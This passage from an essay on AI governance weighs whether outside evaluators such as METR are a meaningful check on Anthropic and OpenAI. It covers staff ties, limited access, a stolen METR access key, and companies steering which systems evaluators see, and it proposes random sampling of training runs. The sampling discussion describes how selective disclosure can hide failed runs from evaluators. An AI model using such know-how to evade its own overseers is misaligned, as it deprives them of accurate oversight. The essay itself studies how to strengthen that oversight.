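Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client company would normally have a conflict of interest.

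METR's record suggests that the ties have not silenced it. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have crossed its own threshold. But both times it also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither finding gave Anthropic a strong reason to end the arrangement. A finding that called for delaying a valuable model by months would be a harder test of both METR and Anthropic.

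A law could give evaluators access without the company's consent, as the law does for bank examiners. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could fund such evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what evaluators see. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access at several rival companies would be an attractive target for thieves, and the nuclear inspectors' hosts had a similar worry.

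Restrictions also let a company influence what evaluators find. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to enter the building, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed access. Even employees acting in good faith may show visitors the systems they know best and describe the others as they believe them to work, which is how the NSA's inspector general accepted a false account of the alert list.

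Random selection would make it harder for the company to steer the evaluator. Suppose a company has done 40 large training runs and something went badly wrong in three of them. If the company picks one run for the evaluator, it can easily avoid all three. An evaluator who picks 10 of the 40 at random has a 59% chance of including at least one of the three, and could then investigate that run for as long as necessary. But to draw that sample, the evaluator needs a complete list of the runs, which the company writes.
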